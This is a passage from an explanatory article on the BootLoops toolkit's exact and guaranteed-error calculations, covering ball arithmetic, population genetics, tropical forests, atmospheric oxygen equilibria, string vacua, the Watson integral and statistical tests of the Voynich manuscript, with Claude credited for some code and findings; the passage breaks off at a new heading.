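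$$\int_0^1r^2(1-r)^{1998}\,dw.$$

The evidence for joint authorship by Madison and Hamilton is 3.1 times the evidence for Madison alone and 3.7 times the evidence for Hamilton alone. A method that allows only one author would slightly favor Madison and exclude the better-supported explanation.

Shared authorship is a serious possibility for these essays. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* argues for collaboration, but much of its criticism of earlier work concerns how the texts were prepared. Mosteller and Wallace did not use the newspaper versions of the first 77 essays. They counted many words by hand, although they knew that hand and machine counts differed, and exact integration cannot correct counting errors. They also never published the full details of their "little book of decisions" about what to count. The paper finds similar problems with reproducibility in more than 90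 studies of the Federalist Papers.

The model may also be wrong to assume that an author uses "upon" at a steady rate and that each word is independent of the others. A writer may repeat a word several times in one passage and then avoid it for pages. Mosteller and Wallace used a distribution that allows for such clustering. Without that allowance, an unusual essay by one author can look like the work of two.

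The choice of evidence is less settled for Shakespeare. Scholars have long divided *Henry VIII* between Shakespeare and John Fletcher, and *Relative contributions of Shakespeare and Fletcher in Henry VIII* (2019) used the rhythm of the verse as well as the most frequent words. Counts of function words omit rhythm, and they can give each author's correct share of the whole play without showing who wrote which scene, unless each proposed division of scenes between the two authors is a separate hypothesis.

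The Bible is the hardest of the three. Researchers already apply word counts to it, as in *Critical biblical studies via word frequency analysis* (2024), but no biblical author left a set of undisputed essays like Hamilton's or Madison's. Scholars have to infer the supposed authors from the same texts they want to divide, and later editors may have changed the wording. How scholars define an "author" limits the result far more than how accurately they compute an integral, and even for the Federalist Papers, sampling error was never the main obstacle.

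## Calculations with guaranteed error in biology and earth science

The evidence for a small evolutionary tree is an exact fraction because the calculation involves only polynomials. Many scientific formulas also contain exponentials, or lead to equations with no explicit solution. A computer then has to round, but it can still calculate a proven limit on the total error. Four groups of BootLoops projects, on rare mutations, gene activity, tropical trees and the rise of oxygen, use such limits or exact fractions.

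### Ball arithmetic

A ball is a number stored as a midpoint $m$ and a radius $r$, and represents every value from $m-r$ to $m+r$. A program that keeps three digits can store 1/3 as 0.333 ± 0.0004, a range that includes the true value.

Every operation has to return a ball that contains all the possible results. If $\circ$ is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, the rule is

$$x\in X,\quad y\in Y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x\circ y\in X\circ Y.$$

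For example, the product of 3 ± 0.1 and 2 ± 0.1 can lie anywhere between 5.51 and 6.51. The midpoints multiply to 6, and the new radius is $3\times0.1+2\times0.1+0.1\times0.1=0.51$. The resulting ball runs from 5.49 to 6.51, which is slightly wider than necessary but contains every possible product. The program rounds every radius upward, so the true value stays inside the ball however long the calculation is. Comparing the radius with the midpoint shows how many digits are certain.

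For functions such as sines and exponentials, the program evaluates a polynomial approximation in balls and adds a proven bound on the part the polynomial omits, as *Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* (2026) explains.

Dividing by a ball that includes zero could give any number, so the result has an infinite radius. *Non-Uniqueness of Weak Solutions to the Unforced Two-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), which uses balls in a proof about fluids, treats such a result as the whole real line. The rule still holds, but the ball no longer gives any information about the value.

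Muller's recurrence is an example. Its hundredth term is about 6, but ordinary arithmetic with sixteen or fifty digits gives 100. Ball arithmetic with the same number of digits follows the same steps and also gives a midpoint of 100, but the radii grow until one of the divisors includes zero. The final answer is then 100 ± ∞, which is clearly not a usable result.

Baller, the BootLoops program for this kind of arithmetic, uses an existing library, Arb. When Schwartz requested 16 digits of the hundredth term, Baller had to raise its working precision from 30 digits to 240 to guarantee the value 6.0000000160995649. If Baller cannot reach the requested accuracy, it returns the name of the test that failed instead of a number.

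The usual precaution is to repeat a calculation with more digits and see whether the answer changes. That could mislead here, because the wrong answer of 100 stays the same when the calculation uses fifty digits instead of sixteen. Repeating the calculation also gives no proven limit on the error, and Schwartz considers it impractical for calculations with millions of operations.

### What the guarantee covers

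If the balls containing two numbers don't overlap, the numbers must be different. If the balls overlap, the numbers could be equal or differ by a tiny amount, so balls can't prove equality. For equalities, Schwartz uses exact fractions or the digit-matching searches described for Feynman integrals.

The guarantee also depends on the software working correctly. *Non-Uniqueness of Weak Solutions* lists this among its assumptions and names the versions of the library and programming language it relies on. *Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* repeats its check with a separate program that stores each interval by its endpoints.

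People can also make mistakes when they copy a guaranteed number into a paper. *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (2026), a number theory paper, reports three such errors found in a late check of its manuscript. In one, the text gave a proven bound of 101.245 for the wrong function, whose maximum is 228.95. None of the errors invalidated a conclusion, and scripts now check the numbers. BootLoops papers are open to the same kind of error, however reliable Baller is.

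### When the balls become too wide

A ball can contain the true value and still be too wide to be useful. With fifty digits of precision, ball arithmetic gives the thirtieth term of Muller's recurrence as 6.0056486887714211 ± 0.000003. The midpoint is wrong by only $8\times10^{-16}$, so the radius is almost four billion times the actual error.

The simplest case is $x-x$. If $x$ is 1 ± 0.1, the answer is exactly zero, but a program that treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated returns 0 ± 0.2. Statistical calculations often have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the probability of the data is a product of hundreds of factors that all depend on the same unknown.

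Suppose a coin gives 100 heads and 100 tails, and the chance of heads is $x=0.5\pm0.01$. The probability of the data is $x^{100}(1-x)^{100}$. Each of the 200 factors can be up to 2 percent above or below 1/2. If a program bounds each factor separately, its upper bound includes the impossible case where all of them are high at once, and is $1.02^{200}\approx52$ times the central value. But $1-x$ falls when $x$ rises, so the true product never exceeds its central value and is at most 4 percent below it.

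The remedy is to keep the connection for as long as possible. With $x=\frac12+\delta$, the two kinds of factor, measured relative to 1/2, are $1+2\delta$ and $1-2\delta$. Multiplying them all together gives

$$(1+2\delta)^{100}(1-2\delta)^{100}=(1-4\delta^2)^{100}=1-400\,\delta^2+R,\qquad 0\le R\le79{,}200\,\delta^4.$$

The program inserts the range for $\delta$ only after the terms proportional to $\delta$ have cancelled. This bounds the product between 0.96 and 1.0008 times its central value.

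Numerical analysts call this a centered Taylor form. BootLoops has a routine for it called ERAS, short for "exact remainder-aware series". Claude wrote it after ordinary balls failed in a calculation on linguistic data. They returned a range of width $10^{22}$, although the true sensitivity to the parameter was a few hundred. The routine comes with test problems that any modified version must solve correctly. Schwartz has since used it for mixture models and population genetics.

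### How selection affects rare mutations

Population geneticists want to know how harmful new mutations are. They can't follow each mutation for thousands of generations, so they count how many chromosomes in a sample carry it. Selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. The site-frequency spectrum is the number of variants found on one chromosome, on two, and so on.

Stanley Sawyer and Daniel Hartl published the standard theory in 1992. For a sample of $n$ chromosomes, the expected number of variants that appear on $k$ of them is

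$$E_k=\theta\binom nk\int_0^1x^{k-1}(1-x)^{n-k-1}\,\frac{1-e^{-S(1-x)}}{1-e^{-S}}\,dx.$$

Here $x$ is a variant's frequency in the whole population, $\theta$ is proportional to the mutation rate, and $S$ measures selection. Negative $S$ means that the variant is harmful. Without selection, the formula reduces to $E_k=\theta/k$. For two chromosomes it gives

$$E_1=2\theta\left(\frac1{1-e^{-S}}-\frac1S\right),$$

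which is about $0.2\,\theta$ at $S=-10$. Selection of this strength therefore removes about four fifths of the differences between two chromosomes.

Rounding becomes a problem with larger samples. If $S$ is a fraction, the answer always has the form $\theta\,(A+Be^{-S})/(1-e^{-S})$, where $A$ and $B$ are also fractions. For variants on one chromosome out of 100, again with $S=-10$, the two terms in the numerator are each about $10^{57}$. They cancel almost completely and leave $E_1=0.918\,\theta$. A program that adds them with sixteen digits gets a result with no correct digits. A program that uses the exact fractions only has to round the exponential, which it can compute to as many digits as necessary.

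Schwartz writes that nobody could evaluate the spectrum accurately for strong selection and large samples. Schwartz's paper with Michael Desai evaluates it in exact rational arithmetic. Geneticists estimate the effects of mutations with programs such as polyDFE, dadi and fastDFE, which use floating-point numbers. Checking these programs against the exact spectra requires guaranteed values.

Conclusions about human mutations are less dependent on them. For harmful variants on a few chromosomes in a large sample, a good approximation is

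$$E_k\approx\frac{\theta}{k}\left(\frac{n}{n+|S|}\right)^k.$$

In the example with 100 chromosomes, this gives $0.909\,\theta$, which is off by 1 percent. The approximation for rare variants improves as the sample grows, and Claude applied the exact solution to the gnomAD database, which contains about 1.46 million copies of most chromosomes. The theory's assumptions probably cause larger errors than the approximation does. The theory assumes a constant population size, but the human population has grown enormously, and growth also produces an excess of rare variants. In a constant-size model, that excess can look like the effect of selection.

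Desai saw limited value in the original question. In the study of neighbouring mutations that he proposed instead, gene conversion explains about 95 percent of the departure from the standard model of ancestry, according to Sina. Rounding adds little to the uncertainty in that percentage, which comes from the model of gene conversion and from the data, since the 5.7 billion pairs of mutations come from only 113 people and are far from independent. Rounding matters more in the project's proofs. If a model can never produce more than a certain amount of association between mutations, data above that limit rule it out, but an approximate limit would not be enough for a proof.

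### Bursts of gene activity

To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA. Many genes are copied in short bursts with long pauses between them, and biologists want to know how often the bursts occur and how many RNA molecules each one produces. They usually cannot watch a gene over time, because counting a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so they infer both from differences between cells at a single moment.

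In the simplest model, a gene switches on and off at random and makes RNA only while it is on. Suppose that it switches on at rate $a$ and off at rate $b$, both measured per average lifetime of an RNA molecule. Let $s$ be the average number of molecules the cell would contain if the gene were always on. The probability of finding $m$ molecules is

$$P(m)=C\int_0^1\frac{(sp)^m e^{-sp}}{m!}\;p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp,$$

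where $C$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $a=b=1$ and $s=10$, cells contain five molecules on average, and about 10 percent of them contain none. If the gene produced the same average steadily, only 0.7 percent of cells would contain none. The number of empty cells therefore carries information about bursts.

The usual fit multiplies these probabilities over hundreds of cells and looks for the values of $a$, $b$ and $s$ that maximize the product. Schwartz points out that standard programs give no limit on the accumulated rounding error. His paper with Martin Hemberg, who works on single-cell data, computes the product in ball arithmetic.

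The multiplication itself is fairly harmless. If each of 500 probabilities is accurate to sixteen digits, the product still has about thirteen correct digits. The danger is in the individual probabilities. For $a=b=1$, a program could calculate the chance of finding no RNA from the series

$$P(0)=1-\frac{s}{2!}+\frac{s^2}{3!}-\frac{s^3}{4!}+\cdots$$

At $s=40$, the answer is 0.025, but the terms of the series grow to about $4\times10^{14}$ before they shrink. In sixteen-digit arithmetic, the rounding errors are as large as the answer. A better program integrates the original formula numerically instead, adding only positive numbers. Ball arithmetic would show which of the two programs can be trusted for a given gene. This helps someone who fits thousands of genes automatically and can't inspect each result.

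The biological conclusions are more vulnerable to measurement problems. If the laboratory method captures only a tenth of the RNA molecules, at random, the data look exactly like those from a gene whose bursts are a tenth of the size, and more accurate arithmetic cannot distinguish the two cases. When bursts are very short, the counts depend almost entirely on $a$ and the ratio $s/b$, so they provide very little information about $s$ and $b$ separately. *Modeling Gene Expression Noise* (2026) cites recent work on the fraction of RNA that experiments capture and on whether the data can determine the burst parameters. For most genes, a well-written approximate program would probably support the same conclusions as Schwartz and Hemberg's.

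### Tree species on Barro Colorado Island

Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory treats all trees alike, whatever their species. Each tree has the same chance of dying, and its replacement is the offspring of a random tree in the plot or an immigrant from the surrounding region. Ecologists want to know how much of a real forest the theory can explain.

Rampal Etienne's 2005 formula gives the probability of a complete list of species counts. It needs two numbers, $\theta$ for the diversity of the region and $I$ for the amount of immigration. For only two trees, the probability that they belong to the same species is

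$$\frac1{1+I}+\frac{I}{1+I}\cdot\frac1{1+\theta}.$$

The first term covers two trees with the same immigrant ancestor, and the second covers two trees whose different ancestors belong to the same species. A plot with thousands of trees could have almost any number of immigrant ancestors, so the formula adds up all the possibilities. The sum contains whole numbers with thousands of digits, while ordinary floating-point numbers stop at about $10^{308}$. Schwartz notes that the probability also obeys an exact recurrence in the species counts, although researchers usually approximate it by random simulation.

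Ecologists fitted the formula to single censuses of Barro Colorado Island within a few years, using software for very large integers, so Sina's report that nobody had evaluated it on a large data set in 20 years is too strong. Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, also mentions that ecologists had other ways of testing the theory.

Claude's result, that the mix of species changes 4.5 times as fast as neutral theory allows, concerns change over time, which a single census cannot show. A short calculation gives an idea of what the theory allows. Suppose a plot has 20,000 trees, 2,000 of them die and are replaced between two censuses, and one species makes up a fraction $p=0.05$ of the forest. Each replacement can remove a tree of that species, add one, or do neither. Ignoring immigration, the variance of the total change is about

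$$2\times2{,}000\times p(1-p)=190,$$

so chance typically changes the species' count by about 14 trees out of 1,000. If the factor of 4.5 applies to the size of the changes, the real figure would be about 62 trees. If it applies to the variance, the figure would be about 29. A change of 29 trees in one species could still be luck, but the same excess across a couple of hundred species could not.

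This rough calculation is enough to reject neutral theory if the reported ratio is even approximately right. The exact method wasn't needed for that conclusion, which is consistent with James O'Dwyer's reply, quoted by Zinner, that the result would "be met with a shrug by many ecologists".

O'Dwyer's alternative was to subtract the effect of chance and study the rest. An exact number would add little here. If the forest changes 4.5 times too fast, chance accounts for at most 22 percent of the variance, so a 1 percent error in that part would alter the remainder by less than 0.3 percent. The model that Schwartz, O'Dwyer and Claude built addresses the harder task of explaining the remainder, which could come from competition, natural selection or a drought that kills some species more than others. According to Zinner, the work is among the 36 manuscripts that Schwartz describes as still being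 explored and verified.

Other researchers have studied the same forest without an exact formula. *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest* (2026) looks at space instead of time. It calculates how often two trees at a given distance belong to the same species, and compares the result with a simulated neutral forest on a grid of 1,360 by 1,360 sites. Beyond 25 metres, this probability falls at nearly the same rate in both, with a slope of 0.0044 in the simulation and 0.0042 in the real forest. This agreement isn't evidence for neutral theory, because the researchers chose how far seeds travel in the simulation to produce it. They also set the rate at which new species appear so that the simulated plot would contain about 280 species, close to the real number of about 300. The informative comparison is between the shapes of the two curves, and simulation is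 accurate enough for that.

### The rise of atmospheric oxygen

Earth's atmosphere contained almost no oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago, when the level rose permanently. Geologists call this rise the Great Oxidation and disagree about its cause. A common approach is to write equations for the processes that supply and remove oxygen, then look for equilibria, where supply and removal balance. A program usually finds an equilibrium numerically, by improving a guess until the equations nearly hold. But a near-solution doesn't prove that a true solution exists close by, or that there is only one.

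The Krawczyk test can prove both. A made-up model with one variable shows how it works. Suppose oxygen enters the atmosphere at a constant rate of 1 and leaves at a rate of $x+x^3$, where $x$ is the amount present. At equilibrium,

$$f(x)=x^3+x-1=0.$$

A numerical search suggests a solution near 0.7, so we test the interval $X=[0.6,\,0.8]$, with midpoint $m=0.7$. The test calculates

$$K=m-Y f(m)+\bigl(1-Y f'(X)\bigr)(X-m),$$

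where $Y$ is a number we can choose, ideally close to $1/f'(m)$. Here $f(m)=0.043$, and the slope $f'(x)=3x^2+1$ lies between 2.08 and 2.92 on the interval. With $Y=0.4$, the bracket lies within ±0.168. Multiplying by $X-m$, which is ±0.1, gives ±0.0168, and so

$$K=0.7-0.0172\pm0.0168=[0.666,\,0.6996].$$

This lies completely inside $X$, so the map $x\mapsto x-Yf(x)$ sends every point of $X$ to a point inside $X$ and brings any two points closer together. Such a map leaves exactly one point where it is, and at that point $f(x)=0$, which proves that $X$ contains exactly one equilibrium. The true equilibrium is about 0.6823.

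With the poor choice $Y=1$, the result is $[0.465,\,0.849]$, which extends beyond $X$ on both sides, so the test fails. A bad $Y$ can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one, so a language model can set up the calculation without anyone having to trust its choice of $Y$. In a model with several variables, $X$ becomes a box and $Y$ a matrix. Schwartz and David Johnston, a geochemist at Harvard, apply the test to a minimal model of the ocean and atmosphere.

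The proof covers only the chosen box, so there could be another equilibrium outside it. This matters for oxygen because Colin Goldblatt, Timothy Lenton and Andrew Watson proposed in 2006 that the early atmosphere had two stable states under the same conditions, one with little oxygen and one with much more. In the high-oxygen state, an ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light and so slows the reactions that destroy oxygen. If they are right, a small disturbance could have pushed the atmosphere from one state to the other. To count all the equilibria in a model, a program has to search the rest of the range. In the made-up example, ball arithmetic shows that $f$ is negative from 0 to 0.6 and positive above 0.8, so there are no others.

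Away from a tipping point, an ordinary solver would almost certainly find the same equilibrium as Schwartz and Johnston. The guarantee becomes valuable near a tipping point, where two equilibria merge and disappear, because an ordinary solver can report a solution that doesn't exist. The Krawczyk test also stops working there, because the slope $f'$ passes through zero, but it reports failure instead of returning a false equilibrium.

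Whether the real atmosphere was near such a point depends on quantities such as the supply of volcanic gases 2.4 billion years ago. Geologists know these quantities far less precisely than a computer can calculate a model's equilibrium. The proof shows what the equations imply, but the explanation of the Great Oxidation still depends on whether a minimal model includes the right processes. Sina and Zinner report O'Dwyer's reaction to the forest result but no reactions from geochemists.

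## Complete searches and proofs that no formula exists

A physicist may want to know whether any version of a theory has a certain property, or a mathematician whether any formula of a certain type equals an integral. One example settles such a question, but a search that finds none settles it only if it covered every case. Some BootLoops programs search finite sets completely, and others prove that no example exists.

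### How to prove that a list is complete

The usual proof that a list is complete is an equation that the full list satisfies and a partial list does not. For example, with three dots, each pair may or may not be joined by a line. If the dots have names, there are $2^3=8$ possible drawings. Without names, many of these look the same, and only four patterns remain: no lines, one line, two lines and a triangle.

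Someone who found these four by trial and error could prove that there is no fifth by counting symmetries, the rearrangements of the dots that leave a pattern unchanged. The empty pattern and the triangle have six each, and the other two patterns have two each. A pattern with $s$ symmetries corresponds to $6/s$ of the eight named drawings, so the complete list must satisfy

$$\sum\frac1s=\frac86,\qquad\text{and indeed}\qquad\frac16+\frac12+\frac12+\frac16=\frac43.$$

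The total of 8/6 comes from counting the named drawings, which can be done without the list. A list that missed the triangle would add up to 7/6, which would show that it was incomplete.

In 1935, Carl Ludwig Siegel published an equation of this kind for lattices, regular grids of points in any number of dimensions. Mathematicians group lattices with the same local arithmetic properties into a "genus", which contains finitely many different lattices. Siegel's mass formula gives the sum of $1/s$ over the whole genus in advance, where $s$ is now the number of symmetries of a lattice.

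Take the 16-dimensional lattices that have one point per unit of volume and whose squared distances are all even whole numbers. The formula gives a total of

$$\frac{691}{277{,}667{,}181{,}515{,}243{,}520{,}000}.$$

Mathematicians know two such lattices. Over the same denominator, they contribute 286 and 405, which add up to the required total of 691, so there is no third.

Checking the sum doesn't catch every mistake. In the example with the dots, a list that contained "one line" twice and left out "two lines" would still add up to 4/3, so a program must also prove that the entries on its list are all different. When a second, independent algorithm exists for the same search, Schwartz also requires both to produce the same list.

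### Bugs and planted controls

A correct proof that a search is complete does not help if the program doesn't do what the proof assumes. Schwartz's main worry is that a bug will make a program silently skip part of a search and then report that it has looked everywhere. This danger predates language models, since Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map depended on a computer checking a long list of cases.

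With an equation like Siegel's, a skipped case usually makes the sum too small. Many searches have no such equation, and an empty result from a faulty program looks the same as one from a correct program. For these searches, BootLoops uses planted controls, which are made-up targets of the same kind and size as the real ones. The researcher hides them and checks that the program finds them.

How well this works depends on the bug. The first plant will expose a bug that stops the program from recognizing any target. If the program skips a random 1 percent of cases, it takes about 300 plants for a 95 percent chance of exposing the bug. If it skips only unusual cases, such as lattice points with a zero coordinate, the plants have to include those cases to reveal it.

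Random sampling can miss an isolated group of solutions even if the code is correct, which is one reason Schwartz prefers complete enumeration where possible. A complete search is feasible more often than the number of cases suggests, because a program can sometimes rule out many cases at once, as it does for the cut points in Medicare's star ratings.

### Listing the vacua of string theory

The size and shape of string theory's six curled-up extra dimensions depend on numbers called moduli. If nothing fixed the moduli, they would normally produce long-range forces that nobody has observed. Fluxes, which resemble magnetic fields through the holes of the extra dimensions, can fix them because they make the energy depend on the shape. Fluxes come in whole-number amounts, so the allowed combinations form a lattice. Each point is a candidate "vacuum", a possible state of the universe with its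 own particles and forces.

A standard toy model gives the extra dimensions a rigid shape and ignores their sizes, which leaves one modulus, the strength of the strings' interactions. The flux consists of four whole numbers in two rows, $(p,q)$ and $(r,s)$, and carries a charge $N=ps-qr$ that must stay below a limit. Adding a multiple of one row to the other gives a different description of the same physics. For each positive $N$, the number of physically different fluxes equals the sum of the divisors of $N$, so a complete list for $N=6$ has $1+2+3+6=12$ fluxes.

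Every flux in the toy model fixes the single modulus. In models with many moduli, a flux may not fix them all. Schwartz asks whether any allowed flux does, as an example of a question that needs the full list. Finding one such flux would answer the question, but ruling them all out requires checking every case. The BootLoops program Terrier lists the fluxes in exact arithmetic and uses Siegel's mass formula to confirm that the list is complete. The Krawczyk test from the oxygen model can then prove that the equations for a vacuum have a solution near a promising candidate.

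The toolkit paper describes this procedure but does not say whether such a flux exists, and leaves the findings to the companion paper *Exact methods for string flux vacua*. Even a complete list would apply to only one choice of extra dimensions, and physicists know of an enormous number of them.

Other physicists have approached the same problem differently. Grimm and van de Heisteeg, in *Exact flux vacua, symmetries, and the structure of the landscape*, explain that the energy's minima are hard to find because it usually contains infinitely many exponential corrections. They used symmetries and algebraic properties of the equations to obtain an exact set of vacua for one class of models. JAXVacua's *Deep observations of the Type IIB flux landscape* describes a mainly numerical algorithm that constructs vacua within a chosen range of the moduli. In an example with two moduli, the distribution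 of vacua differed in places from statistical estimates, which is a good reason to list vacua instead of estimating their number. A mass formula would also make it possible to prove that the list of fluxes is complete, which a numerical search alone cannot do.

### A random walk in three dimensions

The clearest result in this part of the toolkit concerns a walker on an endless cubic grid. At each step, the walker chooses one of the three axes with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, then moves one unit forwards or backwards along it with equal chance. The probability of being back at the start after $n$ steps is

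$$p_n=\int_{[0,\pi]^3}S^n\,\frac{d^3\theta}{\pi^3},\qquad S=a\cos\theta_1+b\cos\theta_2+c\cos\theta_3.$$

For two steps, this gives $(a^2+b^2+c^2)/2$, because the walker has to choose the same axis twice and reverse direction. The Watson integral combines all the $p_n$ in one function:

$$W(w)=\int_{[0,\pi]^3}\frac1{w-S}\,\frac{d^3\theta}{\pi^3}=\sum_{n=0}^\infty\frac{p_n}{w^{n+1}}.$$

At $w=1$, it equals the average number of times the walker is at the starting point, counting the start of the walk. If the three probabilities are equal, the value is about 1.516, so the walker has a 34 percent chance of ever returning.

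In 1939, the mathematician G. N. Watson found an exact formula for this case. It contains the square of a complete elliptic integral,

$$K(k)=\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\theta}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2\theta}},$$

a function that also gives the period of a pendulum with a wide swing. When two of the three probabilities are equal, $W$ is a product of two such integrals with a simpler factor in front. Nobody found a formula for three different probabilities, and nobody knew whether one existed.

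Schwartz worked on this question with Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard, and Thomas Grimm, the string theorist whose work on flux vacua appears above. They proved that no product of this kind works in general. The proof came from an attempt to find a formula, in which the search through the candidates led to an argument that ruled out all of them.

### A proof that others can check by differentiating

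The proof uses the differential equation that $W$ satisfies as $w$ changes. Annihilator first calculated many terms of the series for $W$ and found an equation that fits them. The equation was still a guess, since a later term might not fit, so Annihilator then proved it with creative telescoping, a method from computer algebra.

A walk along a line shows how the method works. The corresponding integral is

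$$V(w)=\frac1\pi\int_0^\pi\frac{d\theta}{w-\cos\theta},$$

and the suspected equation is $(w^2-1)V'+wV=0$. Applying the left-hand side to the integrand, before integrating, gives

$$(w^2-1)\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\frac1{w-\cos\theta}+\frac w{w-\cos\theta}=\frac{1-w\cos\theta}{(w-\cos\theta)^2}=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{-\sin\theta}{w-\cos\theta}\right).$$

The right-hand side is a derivative with respect to $\theta$, so its integral from 0 to $\pi$ is the bracket's value at $\pi$ minus its value at 0. Both values are zero because $\sin\theta$ is zero at both ends. The equation therefore holds exactly, and its solution is $V=1/\sqrt{w^2-1}$.

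Finding the function in the last bracket, called a certificate, is hard, but checking it takes only differentiation and algebra. For the cubic grid, the certificate has a part for each of the three angles and is far too long to handle comfortably by hand, but any computer algebra program can differentiate it. A wrong certificate would fail the check, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a program or a language model found it.

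### Why no product of elliptic integrals fits

The equation for $W$ has order five, meaning that its highest derivative is the fifth. A complete elliptic integral satisfies an equation of order two, so anyone who knows $f$ and $f'$ can express every higher derivative of $f$ in terms of them. Take a product $fg$ of two such functions. All its derivatives are combinations of just four expressions:

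$$fg,\quad f'g,\quad fg',\quad f'g'.$$

The product and its first four derivatives are five functions built from only four expressions, so they must satisfy a linear relation, which is a differential equation of order at most four. Multiplying the product by an algebraic factor, such as a square root, doesn't raise the order as long as the coefficients may contain the same root. If $f = g$, then $f'g = fg'$ and order three is enough.

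| Probabilities along the three axes | Lowest order of the equation | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3 | Square of one complete elliptic integral, with a factor in front |
| Two equal | 4 | Product of two complete elliptic integrals, with a factor in front |
| All different | 5 | No formula of this type |

Finding a fifth-order equation for $W$ does not prove that $W$ needs one, because a function that satisfies an equation of order four also satisfies others of order five. Schwartz therefore had to show that $W$ satisfies no equation of lower order. Even that does not rule out a sum of simpler functions, because a product of two elliptic integrals plus a square root, for example, could also need order five. But the equation for such a sum would split into equations of lower order, and the equation for $W$ is irreducible, meaning that it cannot be split.

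A stronger argument also rules out more complicated combinations. The differential Galois group of an equation describes the symmetries among its solutions, as an ordinary Galois group does for the roots of a polynomial. Functions built from solutions of second-order equations have groups made of small pieces. The group for $W$ is SO(5), the rotations of five-dimensional space, which cannot be built from those pieces. The argument is similar to the classical proof that no formula using radicals solves every polynomial equation of degree five.

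The certificate confirms only that $W$ satisfies the fifth-order equation. Checking that the equation is irreducible and has this group takes further computer algebra. Neither check requires the language model. In October, the full paper by Elkies, Grimm and Schwartz was still in preparation, and Schwartz had published only the outline of the argument.

The theorem excludes one large class of formulas for the general case, but $W$ can still have a closed form at particular probabilities. Elkies, Grimm and Schwartz constructed one set of probabilities at which $W$ can be written using values of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, at multiples of 1/16. $W$ can also be computed to any number of digits, because the differential equation gives a recurrence for the series.

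The same algebra can also lead to a formula. *Lattice Green's function of the hyperkagome lattice* (2026) derives a closed form for the corresponding function on another three-dimensional network, using the function's Galois group. It also reduces the problem to a generalized Watson integral for a cubic lattice. Schwartz gives another way to exclude formulas for Feynman integrals. The differential equation for one of the light-by-light diagrams contains a function from a K3 surface that no combination of logarithms and their generalizations can equal, although the diagram looks as if they should be enough.

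### Testing readings of the Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript has 240 pages with about 38,000 words, on parchment that carbon dating places in the early 1400s, according to Ancient Herald's *Voynich manuscript was bound in the wrong order in the 15th century* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether the text is an unknown language, a cipher or meaningless.

Schwartz treats each proposed reading as a probability model. He fits it to some of the pages, then calculates how probable it makes the rest. Over thousands of words, small differences between two models' probabilities can multiply into an enormous ratio.

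As with the fair coin and its two wrong hypotheses, such a ratio shows only that one model predicts better than the other. A crude model of enciphered Latin could predict much worse than its rival even if the manuscript were enciphered Latin. Schwartz therefore applies the rule of planted controls here too. He counts a failure on the withheld pages against a reading only if the test has detected real text disguised in the same way, such as a known Latin text that someone has enciphered.

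Suppose the test recognizes 95 of 100 disguised texts. A correct reading of the same kind would then fail only 5 percent of the time, so if wrong readings almost always fail, failing the test would lower a reading's odds by a factor of about 20. This is useful evidence but much weaker than the Watson theorem, which rules out infinitely many formulas because they all share a property that $W$ lacks. Nobody knows a property that all possible ciphers share, so the test covers only the kinds of disguise that someone thought to include.

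The Naibbe cipher is an example of what a set of plants could easily miss. It turns Latin or Italian into text that shares many of the Voynich manuscript's statistical properties, and a person could have used it by hand with fifteenth-century materials, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Substitution Cipher Based on The Voynich Manuscript*. The cipher replaces a letter with several symbols and has more than one replacement for the same letter. A test that recognized only simple one-for-one substitutions would provide little evidence about a cipher like this.

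The toolkit paper explains the test but doesn't name the readings that failed it. Those verdicts are in the companion paper, *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*, whose title suggests that it explains how someone produced the text rather than translating it.

Several other researchers doubt that the text is ordinary language. Timm (2014), in *How the Voynich Manuscript was created*, proposed a method that someone could have used to generate it, based on words with similar spellings. Timm (2016), in *Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript*, argued that the distribution of these words is incompatible with natural languages. *A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that the text imitates a language. Part of its evidence is a run of eight consecutive words that start with the same letter, which is almost impossible in natural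 text of this length, according to the paper.

The strength of that evidence depends on how common the letter is. If each word independently had a 10 percent chance of starting with it, 38,000 words would contain about 0.0004 such runs on average. With a 20 percent chance, the average would be about 0.1, so a run would be unusual but far from impossible. A cipher could also produce such runs even if the original language never did.

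*A Glyph Is Not a Letter, a Token Is Not a Word* (2026) cites two papers from a 2022 conference on the manuscript. One found that measurements of the manuscript's words are compatible with some types of encipherment, and the other found that the text resembles meaningless text written by people. Both can be right, because a statistical resemblance to one kind of text doesn't rule out another.

The position of words on the page is a further complication. The blog Cipher Mysteries describes patterns, first noticed by Prescott Currier, in which certain letters and words are more common at particular places in a line. Its author thinks these patterns rule out almost any theory that the text is a simple language. Claude recently found another in one section of the book, where words beginning with the symbols transcribed as "sh" are unusually common as the second word of a line. A model that treats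 the text as one continuous stream of words would miss such patterns, and could perform worse than a rival model for that reason alone.

On 19 October, less than three weeks after Schwartz released BootLoops, Lisa Fagin Davis of the Medieval Academy of America and Colin Layfield of the University of Malta published evidence that the Voynich manuscript's pages are in the wrong order. According to Ancient Herald, they argue that its makers wrote it on loose folded sheets, which someone who couldn't read the text later bound out of sequence. Research that relies on the present order therefore needs to be re-examined, as *No Wonder We Can't Read the Voynich Manuscript* (Lee, 2026) also reports.

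Page order matters less to a test on withheld pages than to an attempt to follow a subject from page to page. But the two halves of a folded sheet may have been next to each other when the scribe wrote them, even if they are now far apart in the book. If one half is fitted and the other withheld, the test is less independent than it appears. Withholding whole sheets would avoid this problem.

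## Recalculating Medicare ratings, ozone readings and trial designs

Three of the companion papers recalculate numbers that follow from a written rule, in Medicare's star ratings, the American ozone standard and the designs of clinical trials. Schwartz wrote all three alone, and neither the agencies nor trial specialists appear to have responded publicly. The toolkit paper explains the calculations, and the companion papers report the results, including how many ratings, monitoring sites and trial designs are affected. Small cases are enough to show how a discrepancy can arise and when it would matter.

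### Auditing a published number

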